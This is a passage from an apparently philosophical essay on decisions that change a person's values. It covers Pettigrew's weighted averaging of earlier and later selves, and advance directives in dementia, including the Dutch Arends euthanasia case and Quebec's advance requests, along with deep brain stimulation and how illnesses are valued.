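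The problem is worse when a nudge reverses a preference people already had. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a man, the Happy Parent, who would rather remain child-free. The government nudges him into adopting a child, and he forms a strong bond with the child and is glad of the nudge. If only his later judgment counts, the nudge was acceptable. Yet the government pushed him towards adopting when he did not want a child, knowing that adopting would change his mind.

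An obvious repair is to require his approval both before and after. That would protect the Happy Parent, but Pettigrew thinks that it would fail a second man, the Unhappy Parent, who slightly prefers parenthood beforehand and would still slightly prefer it afterwards. His trouble is that becoming a parent would greatly lower the value he places on his life, whichever way he imagines it. Pettigrew illustrates the two cases with these numbers:

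| Whose values | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Either man would keep his earlier values if he did not adopt. The Unhappy Parent would approve of adopting both before and after doing it, yet adopting would leave him with a life he values at 12 when he could have had one he values at 120.

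Pettigrew proposes that the person must still approve at both times, but should judge each time by a weighted average of the values he holds at different times, not just his values at that moment. Suppose that before the decision each man gives his present self three quarters of the weight and his later self one quarter. For the Unhappy Parent, adoption scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the government may not nudge him. For the Happy Parent, adoption scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free, so he favors adoption. He would also favor it afterwards, provided he then gives most weight to the self he has become.

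So the repaired test permits the nudge that made the original standard look mistaken. Pettigrew accepts this, but the test requires uncomfortably little weight on the later self. On these numbers, adoption wins if the Happy Parent gives his later self more than one thirtieth of the weight. The more enthusiasm a change produces, the less weight the later self needs, so someone who could manufacture enough enthusiasm could get almost any change past the test.

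Pettigrew limits who may do this. The weights have to be the person's own, and that person may give no weight to a self whose values he finds morally abhorrent. If he has not settled on any weights, the government needs strong evidence of how he would set them. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' ends, which Pettigrew compares to putting party propaganda in schools. He notes that one popular account of autonomy would not prevent this, because it requires only that people endorse their ends on reflection, as the new father does. Since the father's approval cannot protect against this, the government's power has to be limited.

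### One preference seen from two times

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms it by adjusting to limited options, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues against disregarding such preferences altogether. In her view, an adaptive preference can be bad for a person when judged from before she formed it and still track what is good for her afterwards.

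Suppose a gifted girl's parents take her out of school at twelve. She grows into a woman who cares about her home and her village and has no wish to study. At forty, her present life may be better for her than a place at a university, because she has become someone who would get little out of studying. But at twelve, it would have been better for her to grow into someone who loved studying. These two judgments don't conflict, because they compare different options at different stages of her life.

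If Terlazzo is right, later approval matters more to some decisions than to others. The woman's contentment is a strong reason not to force her back into a classroom, but hardly a reason to take other girls out of school. Harman reaches a similar conclusion about deafness. She thinks people can value a deaf adult as he is and still choose an implant for a deaf baby. In general, people's approval of a change they have lived with may be a strong reason not to reverse it but do little to justify imposing it on others. Unfortunately, this gives anyone who wants to impose a change a reason to do so before asking for approval.

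### Four checks on later approval

Approval after a change can be good evidence, depending on how it came about. It matters, for example, whether people would have approved equally of the opposite outcome. Mary would have, so her satisfaction with her health plan is no reason to prefer it to the other one. An employer could check this by assigning the two plans at random and asking both groups of employees whether they were satisfied. If only one group was, its approval would be stronger evidence. Even then, it would be important to ask how well people's lives were going as well as which option they preferred. The Unhappy Parent would be glad if he adopted and slightly sorry if he did not, but Pettigrew still thinks he should remain child-free.

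It also matters whether and how the change caused the approval. The warnings caused Jonathan's approval, but that doesn't undermine it if they worked by making him aware of a real danger. If equally vivid warnings would have turned him against something harmless, such as listening to the radio, his new attitude is better evidence of the warnings' influence than of the risk. The people who issued the warnings could test this by giving other drivers the same facts without the frightening pictures. If those drivers also put their phones away, the facts were probably enough.

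A change may also remove people's means of objecting. Suppose a town lets an AI system allocate its public housing and closes the office that used to hear appeals. Complaints fall almost to zero. The council cannot treat this as approval, because tenants have nowhere to complain, but it could reopen the office and see who comes. Sunstein recalls a more frightening possibility from the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero has come to love Big Brother. Reopening an office would not help him, because he has lost the wish to object as well as the opportunity. To find out what had happened to him, others would have to rely on what he said and wrote earlier, or on people who had escaped the same treatment.

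Finally, a survey may miss the people who were dissatisfied. Suppose that 1,000 people emigrate and 400 go home within ten years. A survey of the 600 who stayed finds that 540, or 90%, are glad they moved. If everyone who went home regrets moving, the true figure is 54%. If people who felt they were losing agency have stopped using AI systems, the remaining users' reports of gaining agency need the same correction. Sometimes the missing people can never be surveyed. Those killed in the Second World War cannot be asked what they think of it, while people who would not have been born without the war can.

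### Showing that a change removed an error

Even if later approval passes all four checks, the people who approve could be wrong. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor offers a way to argue that they are right. He thinks it is often sufficient to compare two positions and examine the step from one to the other. The step is a gain if we can show that it removed an error, for example by resolving a contradiction or taking account of something the earlier position had left out. Taylor believes moral scepticism has distorted modern ideas of practical reasoning, because philosophers who want to defeat the sceptic look for a standard that everybody must accept, whatever they already believe.

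Jonathan's change of mind is a gain by this test if the warnings were accurate. He always wanted to get to work alive, and he had been ignoring a danger to his life, a mistake he could have recognised by his old values. If he went back to phoning while driving, he could not claim to have found a similar mistake in his caution.

Taylor's test also helps with the case of segregation, which was awkward for defenders of the before-standpoint. White southerners who defended segregation commonly relied on false beliefs about Black people, and they denied Black people rights that they considered essential for themselves. A segregationist who abandoned those beliefs and that double standard had corrected errors. We can say this without assuming that people judge better just because they live later. If a society instead adopted the same false beliefs, the test would count against its later view.

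Some changes involve no error that anyone can identify. The reluctant father correctly predicted that he would become boring and contented. His new tastes do not correct a mistake in his old ones, so the test cannot settle whether he should have had the child. It also cannot settle some disputes in which people do allege an error. A religious convert may believe that she was once blind to the truth, while someone who has lost the same faith believes that she was once deceived. To make progress, one of them would have to show the other's mistake using something the other already accepts, and they may not have enough in common to do so.

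A change can also remove one error and take away something else that people value. An emigrant might lose both a prejudice and her closeness to her parents. Taylor's test gives her a reason to welcome the first loss, but not a way to decide whether it was worth the second. The test also requires someone who can still explain the earlier view well enough to defend it. If everyone who held that view has died or changed, people may accept objections to it that its defenders could easily have answered.

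## What medicine and law do when the earlier and later person disagree

Doctors sometimes have to act on one of two conflicting judgments by the same patient. A woman with early dementia may ask to die if she ever has to live in a nursing home, and then seem fairly content once she lives in one. A man with a brain implant may want different things depending on whether it is on or off. Health agencies face the problem on a larger scale when they decide how bad it is to live with an illness, because people who have it often rate it less harshly than people who only imagine it. These fields have had to adopt rules without establishing whether the earlier or the later judgment has more authority in general.

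### Margo and her directive

In 1991 an American medical student, Andrew Firlik, wrote about a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She said she was enjoying her mystery novels, though her place in the book changed unpredictably from day to day, and she painted the same simple picture repeatedly. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* quotes a description of her as "carefree, always cheerful". The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed her case in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993), but imagined that before she became ill she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

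Dworkin thinks respect for Margo requires doctors to follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music or avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life good as a whole. Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that, on this view, people are worse off when their critical interests go unmet, and that Dworkin generally ranks them above experiential interests. If Margo always prized her independence, years of cheerful dependence could make her life worse by her own standards, even though she no longer remembers them.

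Dworkin reaches the same result from autonomy, which he understands as the capacity to shape a life according to one's own convictions. Margo has lost this capacity, so her present wishes cannot overrule a decision she made while she had it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* uses the term "precedent autonomy" for what is respected when we follow an actual earlier decision made in anticipation of the present circumstances. Parfit's young Russian defended his earlier self because he feared losing his ideals while still of sound mind. Dworkin's defence instead depends on Margo no longer being able to judge her life as a whole, so it would not help Old Person, whose mind still works well after he becomes a father.

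In 1995 the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied to Dworkin that people who sign such directives may know little about dementia and may not realise they could be happy with it. Margo can no longer revise her instructions when she learns something new, as a competent patient could. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives an overall shape, since many live day to day. Her main concern was for the patient as she is now, who would die because of convictions that no longer mean anything to her.

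The objection from ignorance is weaker for someone who has nursed a parent through the disease. Dresser's concern for the present patient is harder to answer. Dworkin can say that Margo has a stake in how her whole life goes whether or not she knows it, much as people can have a stake in what happens after their deaths. But following Margo's earlier wishes would deprive her of years she would enjoy, whereas a dead person loses nothing when others keep a promise to her. Dworkin accepted that there might be good reasons to treat Margo as she now wishes, but insisted that doctors who did so would be violating her autonomy.

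Both assume that the conflict is between a past self who had values and a present self who has only pleasures. The philosopher Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* disputes this. She argues that many patients with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Someone who values an activity thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and usually ties her sense of her own worth to it. She can do this without remembering her past or considering her life as a whole. One of Jaworska's examples is a patient known as Dr. B, who took pride in helping a researcher with his project and regarded the other activities at his day centre as filler.

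If Jaworska is right, a patient like Dr. B has critical interests now, and his carers should help him act on them even if he could not organise the work himself. It is less clear that Margo has such interests, since she may only be enjoying herself. To find out, a doctor would have to ask what Margo is proud of, or what upsets her when it goes wrong, because a memory test would not show this.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

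Dutch courts had to decide a real case that was less clear-cut than Margo's partly invented one. In 2016 the geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom Wijsbek and Nys (2022) call Mrs. Cornel in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and Mrs. Cornel was determined to avoid the same end. When doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease in 2012, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband but was "still somewhat competent". In 2015 she changed this to a request for euthanasia "when I consider the time right". Buijsen reports in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* that she often said at home that she wanted to die, and always added "but not now".

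Mrs. Cornel, a former teacher, entered a nursing home in March 2016. She gave the other residents tasks as if they were her pupils and became distraught when they ignored her. At night she roamed the corridors and banged on doors, looking for her husband. About twenty times a day, she told the staff that she wanted to die. Yet Arends asked her three times whether she wanted help to die, and she never said yes. Buijsen reports that one of her answers was roughly "not now, it has not gotten that bad yet". A doctor who met her there found her cheerful.

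Arends consulted two independent doctors, the care team and the family, who all agreed that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably. On the day, Arends secretly put a sedative in her coffee so that she would not panic or resist. Mrs. Cornel half rose while Arends was injecting the drug that would put her into a coma, and her family held her down. Arends took the movement for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

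A review committee found that Arends had broken the rules. It concluded that the two versions of the directive contradicted each other and that she should have stopped when her patient moved. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case against a doctor since the Dutch euthanasia law took effect in 2002. The district court acquitted Arends in 2019, reasoning that a written request would be pointless if the patient had to confirm it after losing the ability to do so.

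In April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the acquittal and, in a separate judgment, quashed the warning. It held that a doctor may carry out a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the request specifically covers that situation and the case meets the other legal conditions. The doctor may look beyond the wording to what the patient meant, but must also watch for behavior or remarks suggesting that the patient's condition is not the one the patient had in mind. The suffering must be unbearable, though dementia alone can cause such suffering. There is reason to consult two independent doctors instead of the usual one. A doctor who expects unpredictable behavior may give a sedative beforehand.

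Buijsen thinks the court argued badly. It relied on parliamentary papers about twenty years old and never mentioned the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects both life and private life. The statute applies to patients who can no longer express their will, and on a literal reading that might include only people in a deep coma. He accepts that the court may still have reached the right interpretation. Wijsbek and Nys are torn about the case. They think it made no sense to ask Mrs. Cornel for confirmation, because she did not understand what euthanasia was or recognise herself in a mirror, but they also sympathise with people who find it reprehensible to kill a conscious human being who does not know what is about to happen.

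### Written requests in the Netherlands and Quebec today

*EuthanasieCode* (2026), in force since January 2026, explains to doctors how the Dutch euthanasia review committees (RTE) apply the law. A patient who can still decide about euthanasia can withdraw her earlier request by objecting to it. Once she has lost that ability, an objection no longer withdraws the request, but it still counts as evidence. Clear statements or consistent behavior at odds with the request may show that the situation she dreaded has not come about. The doctor must try to communicate with her, but need not ask whether she now wants to live or die.

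The code also requires the doctor to be convinced that the patient is suffering unbearably at the time, not merely that she is in the circumstances she described. So a Dutch doctor could not lawfully perform euthanasia on someone as contented as Margo, however plainly she had once asked for it. The earlier self determines whether there is a request, but a doctor may act on it only if the later self is suffering. The later self's feelings therefore carry more weight than what she says she wants.

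Doctors have to infer this suffering, and the directive may influence what they see. RTE's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, describes a woman in her sixties who wandered the corridors of a closed ward, crying out and weeping. No medication could calm her. The doctor visited her six times in two months and found nothing in her words or behavior that counted against her written request. Her misery seems beyond doubt. But the report also treats her suffering as understandable because her greatest fears had come true, and those were fears she had when she wrote the directive. In a less obvious case, a doctor who knew what the patient had dreaded might see horror where another doctor would see restlessness. It would help if someone who had not read the directive also assessed the patient's distress.

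Such cases are rare. RTE received 499 reports of euthanasia for dementia in 2025, and in seven of them (1.4%) the patient could no longer decide for themselves. Buijsen counted 14 out of 947 (1.5%) between 2012 and 2019, so there is little sign that the court's ruling made doctors much readier to act on a directive alone. Nearly everyone who gets euthanasia for dementia asks for it while they can still decide. Some of them probably die sooner than they would like, because they do not trust anyone to carry out their wishes later.

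Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical assistance in dying since October 2024, and The Gentle Light's *Quebec's advance-request MAID program presents a complex example for other jurisdictions* reports more than 2,100 approved requests. Under the province's statute, Québec Official Publisher's *End-of-Life Care* (2014), a person can make an advance request only if she already has a serious and incurable illness that will take away her capacity to consent. A doctor or specialised nurse helps her describe the signs of illness that should trigger the request. The signs must be medically recognised, and a professional must be able to observe them. The radio station CKOM reports that one 46-year-old woman, Demontigny, includes her ability to remember her children among the conditions for her request.

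Once Demontigny can no longer consent, the signs she listed will count as her consent if she shows them repeatedly, her decline is advanced and irreversible, and a professional has reason to believe that she is suffering unbearably. Quebec, like the Netherlands, requires that the person be suffering at the time, but it asks people to specify more exactly when they want others to act. The statute also covers patients near death who ask for assistance in the ordinary way and agree in writing to receive it even if they lose capacity. If such a patient refuses after losing capacity, her refusal must prevail. Federal criminal law still requires capacity immediately before an assisted death, so Quebec's advance requests conflict with it.

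### A patient with a switch

Dementia can't be reversed, so nobody can bring the earlier Mrs. Cornel back to ask what she thinks. When deep brain stimulation changes a person, doctors can sometimes bring the earlier person back and ask. Surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into the brain, often to relieve the stiffness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. The stimulation can also affect mood and self-control. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a review of its use in one common target area, lists mania among the more frequent psychiatric effects. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who attacked hospital staff and tried to steal bath towels after his operation. His aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation, which gave his doctors good evidence that the stimulation was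 causing it.

The Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a harder case in 2004. Stimulation had restored a 62-year-old man's ability to move about despite Parkinson's disease, but it had also made him manic, and medication did not help. When his doctors turned the stimulation down, the mania disappeared and his judgment returned, but he was too disabled to leave his bed. He could either live bedridden in a nursing home with his judgment intact or stay on a psychiatric ward, mobile but manic.

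The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off because, as *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* explains, they considered him unable to give informed consent while he was manic. A manic person may understand the options well enough to repeat them and still be unable to take the drawbacks seriously. With the stimulator off, he could weigh the drawbacks, and he chose to have it turned on and live on the psychiatric ward.

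The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests that the patient may have felt more himself when stimulated, but this is a guess, since no testimony from him supports it. He may simply have hated being bedridden. Whatever his reason, he knew far more about his options than most people who face a transformative choice, because he had already lived in both conditions. The doctors also did not have to treat his answer as final, since they could turn the stimulation down again in a year and ask whether he still agreed.

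The doctors asked him with the stimulation off because he was competent in that state. That state was also closer to how he had been before the operation, but a patient's less altered state may not always be the competent one. Suppose that stimulation lifted a severe depression that had left a woman unable to imagine any future. The doctors would do better to ask her with the device on, although it had altered her. Asking in the less altered state is therefore a rule of thumb that works when the alteration clouds the patient's judgment.

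### Who decides how bad an illness is

Health agencies compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years they produce. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in a state as bad as death counts as 0, and most illnesses fall in between. These values come from people's judgments. In an early study, Sackett and Torrance (1978) found that members of the public valued life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56.

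The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, prefers to have patients describe their own condition on a standard questionnaire, which covers things like pain and mobility, and then have a sample of the public judge how bad that condition would be. This is like Old Person learning facts about parenthood from his friends but judging their value for himself. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency has instead preferred valuations from people who are living with the condition.

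Whether the Swedish rule is better for patients depends on the treatment. Suppose one treatment gives a dialysis patient ten more years of life on dialysis, and another gives a similar patient ten years of full health instead of ten years on dialysis.

| Whose value for dialysis | Ten more years on dialysis | Ten years of full health instead of dialysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| The public (0.39) | 3.9 | 6.1 |
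| Dialysis patients (0.56) | 5.6 | 4.4 |

An agency that uses the patients' figure will pay more to keep them alive and less to cure them. Because they have adapted to the illness, a cure looks less valuable.

Supporters of public values argue that taxpayers fund the service and that any of them could fall ill. They add that patients may have lowered their standards to fit what they can still do. Supporters of patients' values answer that healthy people focus on what they would lose and overlook how much of their life would stay the same. A healthy person writing an advance directive may likewise fail to foresee how her standards will change, a problem Wijsbek and Nys call response shift.

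Having experienced both conditions does not guarantee a neutral view of them. Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, and their ratings were close to those of people who had never had one. The man with the stimulator had also experienced both of his conditions, but he was in one of them when he judged.

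### From one patient to a whole society

These practices have some rules in common. Where doctors can choose, they ask the patient in the state that interferes least with her judgment, and encourage her to record her wishes early, while she can still explain them. RTE gives more weight to a directive that the patient has updated, confirmed or written in her own words than to an old printed form. In Quebec, people list signs that let someone else check later whether the moment they had in mind has arrived. Both legal systems still consider the patient's distress when her opinions carry much less weight.

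A society considering a large change could copy much of this. Before starting, people could write down what they hope to gain, which losses would make them want to stop, and how an observer could recognize those losses. They could renew the document every few years and keep the old versions, so that anyone could see how their standards had changed.

Medicine relies on people whom the illness has not changed. Mrs. Cornel could no longer assess her own case, so two independent doctors did it for her. When a whole society changes, its assessors change too. The society could ask for help from countries or communities that stayed out of the change, if there are any. The man with the stimulator could also quickly return to a clear state of mind, but people born after a change have no earlier state to return to.

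Doctors can discount what a manic patient says because mania has damaged his judgment. But people who have grown up under a new institution may reason as well as their grandparents did and still want different things. Grandparents who left instructions to ignore those wishes would be assuming that the new values were a kind of illness. They would also be deciding for other people, while Mrs. Cornel's directive applied only to herself.

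Doing nothing when in doubt also has different consequences in medicine and in society. A Dutch doctor who is not convinced that her patient is suffering does nothing, so the patient lives and the decision can still be changed. In a gradual handover of control to AI systems, doing nothing lets the handover continue, perhaps past the point where anyone could reverse it. A rule that required distress before anyone intervened would never interrupt a handover that kept people comfortable. Margo's contentment is a strong reason to leave her alone because the alternative is her death. But people who were content under a handover could take back some control for a while and would still be alive to say whether they preferred it.

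## Weighing earlier and later selves against each other

Doctors and courts usually have to follow one of a patient's judgments and overrule the other, since a doctor like Mrs. Cornel's cannot half carry out a directive. Someone planning her own life has more room for compromise, because she can let both her present and later values influence a decision. Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020) explains how. He treats a person as a group of selves who exist at different times and may have different values. The present self decides for the whole group. In a short essay for Cardiff University, he adds that this self will eventually pass that power to the next one.

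The group values an outcome by averaging what its members think of it:

U(o) = a1 × u1(o) + a2 × u2(o) + …

Here o is an outcome, u1(o) is the value the first self places on it, and a1 is that self's weight. The weights for each outcome add up to 1. U then replaces V in the usual formula for expected value.

The probabilities come from the present self alone. All of a person's selves want their beliefs to be true, so the present self can treat what the others believe as evidence and then rely on her own conclusions. Pettigrew thinks the others have no grounds to object to this. They would have grounds to object if she used only her own values, because a self who loves music instead of physics isn't making a mistake.

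Someone who favors judging by the values held before the change might reply that those values already include whatever concern a person has for her later self. Pettigrew distinguishes what someone values now from the values she should use to decide. Old Person may not care at all how New Person will feel, but we can still ask whether he should take those feelings into account.

Pettigrew averages because any other compromise is further from everyone's ratings than it needs to be. Suppose three people rate a trip to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and a game of darts at 6, 9 and 3. A joint rating of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be a poor compromise, because raising the darts rating to 4 would bring it closer to all three people's ratings. He argues that, on the appropriate measure of distance, joint ratings can always be improved in this way unless they are already a weighted average of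 the individual ratings.

### Three simpler answers

Averaging a person's earlier and later values makes sense only if their basic values change. Pettigrew accepts that someone who wants lemon sorbet on Monday and dark chocolate on Friday has the same basic value all week, the pleasure of eating. He rejects this kind of explanation for Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work, but police training would probably make her value conformity much more. The one thing she would value throughout is getting whatever she prefers at the time. If that were her only basic value, she should take any job that would change her preferences to fit the job well enough, however little she now wants to become that person. Pettigrew thinks this gives her present values too little weight.

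Another answer is to defer to a person's preferences about her own preferences. These often change along with her ordinary ones, as they did for the reluctant father. Pettigrew adds that they have no special authority even when they stay the same. A man who enjoys television talent shows but wishes he preferred Handel could end the conflict either by learning to love Handel or by giving up the wish. David Strohmaier (2021), reviewing the book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, suggests this view deserved more than the three pages Pettigrew gives it.

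The most ambitious alternative is that there is one correct set of values, and people whose values change have only changed their opinions about which values are correct. Aneri could then treat her later self as someone who may know better. Pettigrew agrees that some things are objectively worse than others, such as the end of the world compared with a scratched finger. But this view also requires facts about exactly how much better or worse self-direction is than conformity, or a life in physics than a life in a band. He finds it implausible that such facts exist.

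### A choice about parenthood, in numbers

Suppose a man rates a child-free life at 10 and parenthood at 6. He will rate parenthood at 12 if he becomes a parent, and will still rate a child-free life at 10 if he doesn't. Let a be the weight given to his present self's ratings and 1 − a the weight given to his later self's.

| Who is judging | Child-free life | Parenthood |
|---|---:|---:|
| Present self (weight a) | 10 | 6 |
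| Later self in that life (weight 1 − a) | 10 | 12 |
| Weighted average | 10 | 12 − 6a |

Parenthood is the better choice if 12 − 6a is greater than 10, so a, the weight he gives his present self, must be below one third. If he weights his two selves equally, parenthood scores 9 and he should stay child-free. If he gives his present self a weight of only a quarter, parenthood scores 10.5 and he should have the child.

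So far he has been certain how parenthood would change him. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance his values would stay the same, so both selves would rate parenthood at 6. With a quarter of the weight on his present self, the expected value of parenthood is 0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.6, and he should stay child-free after all. He would have to be about 89% sure of the change for parenthood to be the better choice.

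The critical weight depends on how enthusiastic the later self would be. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5, but as a police officer she would rate police work at 10. If she ignores her past selves, she should join the police if she gives her present self less than five sevenths of the weight.

### Who should get more weight

Later selves have a claim because they will live with the result. Pettigrew imagines a group whose members take turns being the only one who can make decisions. Whoever is deciding should consider what the others want, even if she doesn't share their wishes. He thinks the present self is in a similar position.

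The claims of earlier selves are more controversial. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and gives the example of Blandine. She spent years practising music and studying while her friends went out, but has recently lost interest in music and wants to study physics. She would not have her university place without that work. He compares her to Roshni, whose grandmother gave up many of her own interests to educate her. If Roshni is nearly undecided about going to university, she can reasonably let her late grandmother's wishes tip the balance. Pettigrew thinks people who have justly benefited from a sacrifice should give some weight to the wishes of whoever made it, and more weight if the sacrifice was greater.

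To rule out moral blackmail, Pettigrew adds that a sacrifice must not be a disguised investment. If a man does a woman favors so that she will feel obliged to date him, the favors earn his wishes no weight. But this condition may exclude too much. If Blandine practised in order to become a musician, she was also hoping for a return, and by this test her present self owes her past self nothing. Pettigrew supposes instead that she worked so that her later self would be free to choose. With that motive, she would have much less to complain about if her later self chose physics.

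Many people also care more about themselves next year than in thirty years. The risk of dying explains little of this. Imagine someone who would rather have one block of chocolate today than two in a week, although she enjoys each extra block as much as the last. To justify this by the risk of death, she would need to think she had at least an even chance of dying within the week. Pettigrew instead adopts Parfit's defense that a nearer self usually shares more of her current memories, beliefs and hopes, so she may favor that self as she would a close friend over a stranger.

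If a later self's weight depends on its closeness to the self making the decision, a self whom a change has greatly altered counts for less. This makes it harder to justify a change by the enthusiasm it will produce, because a change drastic enough to raise someone's rating from 8 to 128, as the Happy Parent's did, might also leave him with little in common with his former self. This weighting protects less against gradual drift, because when a person changes by small steps, the self who will live with each step is similar to the one deciding on it and so receives nearly full weight.

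Pettigrew offers most of these points as considerations and places few strict limits on the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that his theory therefore gives limited practical guidance. She discusses his example of Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to do so now, but knows that in retirement he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives more weight to the self he is closest to, he should make the commitment. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, against the wishes of her more generous older self. The formula would allow her to give morally better values more weight, but she would need a moral judgment that the formula doesn't provide.

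The formula is still useful for finding out how much the answer depends on the weights. In the parenthood example, people only have to defend a view about whether the present self deserves more than a third of the weight, not an exact figure. They would be wise to settle that before calculating the totals, since anyone who picks the weights afterwards can get either answer.

### Selves who may never exist

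The man in the example decides which of two later selves will exist. Bykvist (2019) points out in *Paul’s Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences* that choices that change a person's preferences already have an extensive literature. Some of it is much older than Paul's book. Pettigrew cites work by Phillip Bricker from 1980 and named his own book after Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006).

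Pettigrew's formula counts a self's rating of an outcome only if that self exists in it, so it counts the later parent's rating of parenthood but not of the child-free life. We could instead count every possible self's rating of both lives. Suppose the later parent would rate a child-free life at 3, and the later child-free self would rate parenthood at 6. If the present self and the two possible later selves each get a third of the weight, parenthood averages 8 and a child-free life about 7.7. Pettigrew's formula with equal weights favored the child-free life instead, 10 to 9.

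His restriction seems reasonable, because ignoring a parent who never comes to exist wrongs nobody. It also means that regret counts only to the extent that it lowers how someone rates the life she has. Pettigrew gives the example of Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel and will regret either choice. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Suppose she now rates writing it at 8 and not writing it at 5. If she writes it, her later rating of that choice will be 4, and if she doesn't, her rating of not writing it will stay at 5. With equal weight on her present and later ratings, writing averages 6 and not writing averages 5, so she should write the novel even though she will be sorry she did. That may be the right answer, since she cannot avoid regret by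 choosing differently.

### Putting two selves on one scale

The parent's rating of 12 means little unless he and his earlier self use the same scale. Similarly, 20 degrees is mild in Celsius but well below freezing in Fahrenheit. A standard way to measure someone's values is to assign 0 to her worst outcome and 100 to her best, then offer her gambles between the two. If she is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 60.

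The two end points are arbitrary, so we could double all of a self's numbers and add 1 without misrepresenting how that self compares outcomes. If we did this to the parent alone, his 12 would become 25. Parenthood would then score higher whenever the present self had less than about four fifths of the weight, although nobody's feelings had changed. Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs (2015) with first raising this problem for the different selves of one person.

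Scoring every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1 doesn't make earlier and later selves comparable. A man could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream by imagining more horrible tortures, because the ice cream would be further from the bottom of his scale. We also can't match the scales using something a person seems to value as much as ever, such as chocolate ice cream. Once Aneri is a contented police officer, any outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream is also one in which she has a job she loves, so she values that whole outcome more highly.

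Pettigrew proposes comparing differences, a method he calls matching intervals. Suppose that before he had a child, the man rated keeping his job 6 points above losing it. Later he might be able to judge that his liking for parenthood has grown by as much as that old difference. If so, his rating of parenthood has risen from 6 to 12 on the original scale. A second match, using another outcome, would fix the rest of the new scale.

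People may well be able to make such comparisons, but only from memory, after the change. A man who is still deciding can only predict what he would say, perhaps by asking parents how strongly they used to feel. The parents' memories may mislead them, as the former colostomy patients' memories perhaps did.

### Treating one's future self as a stranger

Using other people's reports brings back Paul's worry about authenticity, because a person who relies on them learns about his own future the way he would learn about a stranger's. Pettigrew supposes that 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. A man with no other evidence could use these figures to estimate how much he would value it. His estimate would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

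Like Dougherty and colleagues, Pettigrew sees nothing inauthentic in using such figures as evidence about oneself. He contrasts this with adopting the majority's moral opinions, which means giving up one's own judgment.

This deals with Paul's complaint about evidence, but one could also object to treating a future self as another member of a group, with wishes that the present self must accommodate. Pettigrew partly answers this objection. He denies that people must weigh all their selves equally, because having to do so would alienate them from their own decisions. But Callard's music student is trying to become a certain kind of listener, and she does not think of that listener as another party with competing interests. Pettigrew's formula treats a self she aspires to become the same as one she merely expects to become, unless she weights them differently.

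### Outvoting the present self

Even if every later self has a say, an option can't win under Pettigrew's approach just by producing many contented ones. His weights add up to 1, so he compares average ratings rather than totals. Ten later selves who each rated their life at 12 would beat forty who each rated theirs at 5, by 12 to 5. If he added up the ratings, the forty would win by 200 to 120.

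Later selves can still outweigh the present self if there are enough of them. Suppose the man in the parenthood example counts each year of his life as one self, expects to live another thirty years, and weighs all the selves equally. His present self then has 1/31 of the weight, far below one third, so parenthood wins easily.

He could prevent this by reserving a fixed share for his present self, or by giving less weight to more distant selves. If each year's self gets half the weight of the one before, all his later selves together can never outweigh the present one, and he stays child-free. If each gets three quarters of the weight of the one before, his present self has only about a quarter of the total, and he chooses parenthood. So whether his later selves outvote his present one depends on how steeply he reduces the weights, which Pettigrew largely leaves to him.

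### When the selves are different people

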